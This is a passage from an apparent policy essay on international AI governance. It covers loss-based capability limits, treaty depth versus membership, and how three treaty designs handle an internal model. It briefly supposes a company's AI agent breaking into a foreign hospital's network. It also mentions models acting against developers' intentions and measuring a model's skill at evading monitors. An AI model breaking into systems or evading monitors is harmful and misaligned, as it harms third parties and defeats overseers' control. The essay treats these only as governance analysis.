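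It does offer a measure called perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight on average, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested in November that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements.

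Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but objects that loss reflects only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of about 0.90 and scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

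Kaplan also objects that companies could alter training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). They would also rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Companies held at a limit could also use the time to find better training methods, Kaplan argues in a reply cited in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after training, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research, with external auditors working inside the companies to verify the figures.

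Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in which measure is used, but the comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is valid regardless of who makes it. A loss figure written into a treaty would start to become outdated as soon as training methods changed. Both companies' proposals rest on the principle that a developer must show its safeguards work before it passes an agreed point. The treaty could safely include that principle and leave the measurements to a technical body that can revise them.

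### Depth and membership

The AI Convention's negotiators gave up direct rules for companies so that more states would join. Stoyanova notes that framework conventions like this one are the exception among Council of Europe treaties. Whether this trade-off was wise depends partly on an old argument in political science.

Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the early 1990s that states comply with most treaties most of the time, and that failures usually come from vague wording or lack of capacity, so punishment matters little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that high compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs more enforcement.

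The argument fits the AI Convention well, since a Party may comply by keeping the laws it already has, as the EU will with its AI Act. The Conference of the Parties could therefore report full compliance even if no developer had changed anything. The treaty also adds to many existing mild commitments. GPPi cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, most of them non-binding.

The best reply is that states sometimes strengthen treaties that demand little at first. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did not require any country to cut its use of any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required its parties to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases, and by 1992 they had agreed to end it in rich countries by 1996. States also strengthened the ECHR. At first, individuals could bring complaints only against states that had accepted their right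 to do so, as Britain did in 1966 and Türkiye in 1987. Accepting that right became mandatory for all parties in 1998.

These successes had advantages that the AI Convention lacks. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders, which gave them a reason to join, and it let a two-thirds majority tighten existing cuts for all parties. An amendment to the AI Convention takes effect only once every Party has accepted it. Scientists also announced the ozone hole two months after governments had signed the Vienna Convention, and industry soon had substitutes. The 1992 climate convention started in much the same way, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol that followed, and Canada left it.

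A separate protocol on frontier systems would avoid the unanimity problem, because it would bind only the states that joined it. The Council of Europe has used protocols to add a ban on human cloning to its biomedicine treaty within a year, and rules on electronic evidence to its cybercrime treaty in 2022. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a 1998 article that an agreement which starts with the keenest states and admits others later can end up deeper than one that includes every state from the beginning, because the keen states settle the rules before the reluctant ones have a vote.

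### A strict treaty without the main host states

If the EU, Norway, Switzerland and Canada adopted such a protocol while the United States, China and Britain stayed out, it would directly bind few frontier developers, perhaps only France's Mistral. But its members could set conditions for selling models to their citizens, including conditions on what a company did before the sale and in other countries. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, inspects medicine factories in India and can keep out the products of a plant that refuses inspection. Members could similarly bar a model whose developer had not assessed it before internal use or would not open its records.

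This would be a real but limited incentive for a company that sells worldwide. It has no effect on a model that the company never intends to sell, and inspectors who read the records after an accident cannot prevent it. Companies might also withhold models from the members' markets, as Meta has done in the EU.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a mixed precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the United States largely stopped using the mines for decades, so the treaty may have influenced it anyway. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because of the threat from Russia. A strict AI treaty would face similar strain if its members believed rivals outside it were gaining a decisive advantage.

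Still, the main host states have not joined even with the present loose text. A strict protocol would risk losing only middling members such as Japan, and they could remain in the main treaty.

### The internal model under three designs

In the earlier example, a company uses its new model internally from January and releases it in July. Suppose that in March one of its agents breaks into a hospital's network abroad, and that the host state wants to do as little as the treaty allows.

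| | Full discretion | Fixed aims with free means | Uniform rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The company follows an industry code if it wishes | The company must assess the model before internal use, with tests the state has approved | The company must run the treaty's tests, if the treaty's definition covers the model |
| March | The company decides whom to tell | The company must tell the regulator within days, and the state must tell the other Parties | The same, on a common form |
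| After March | The state need do nothing | The regulator can examine the model and impose a penalty | The regulator applies the treaty's penalty |

Under full discretion the company passes no part of the test before July, and the hospital may never learn whose agent it was.

Uniform rules work best if they fit the models they cover. Every developer has to run the same tests, so none gains by moving to another state, and other states can compare the results. But suppose the treaty covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and this one was trained with 8 × 10^25. The company then has no duty under the treaty in January or in March, although the model is among the most capable in the world. The Parties would have to agree on an amendment to correct the threshold, and the host state could block it.

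If the treaty fixes the aims, it covers the same model because the duty applies to frontier developers however they train. A reluctant host state can still choose weak tests, and the January assessment might well miss the danger. But the state cannot avoid the report in March or refuse its own regulator access to the model. Its remaining way to avoid oversight is to give that regulator only three inspectors, none of whom can read the logs. Probably only outside experts who visited the regulator would discover this.
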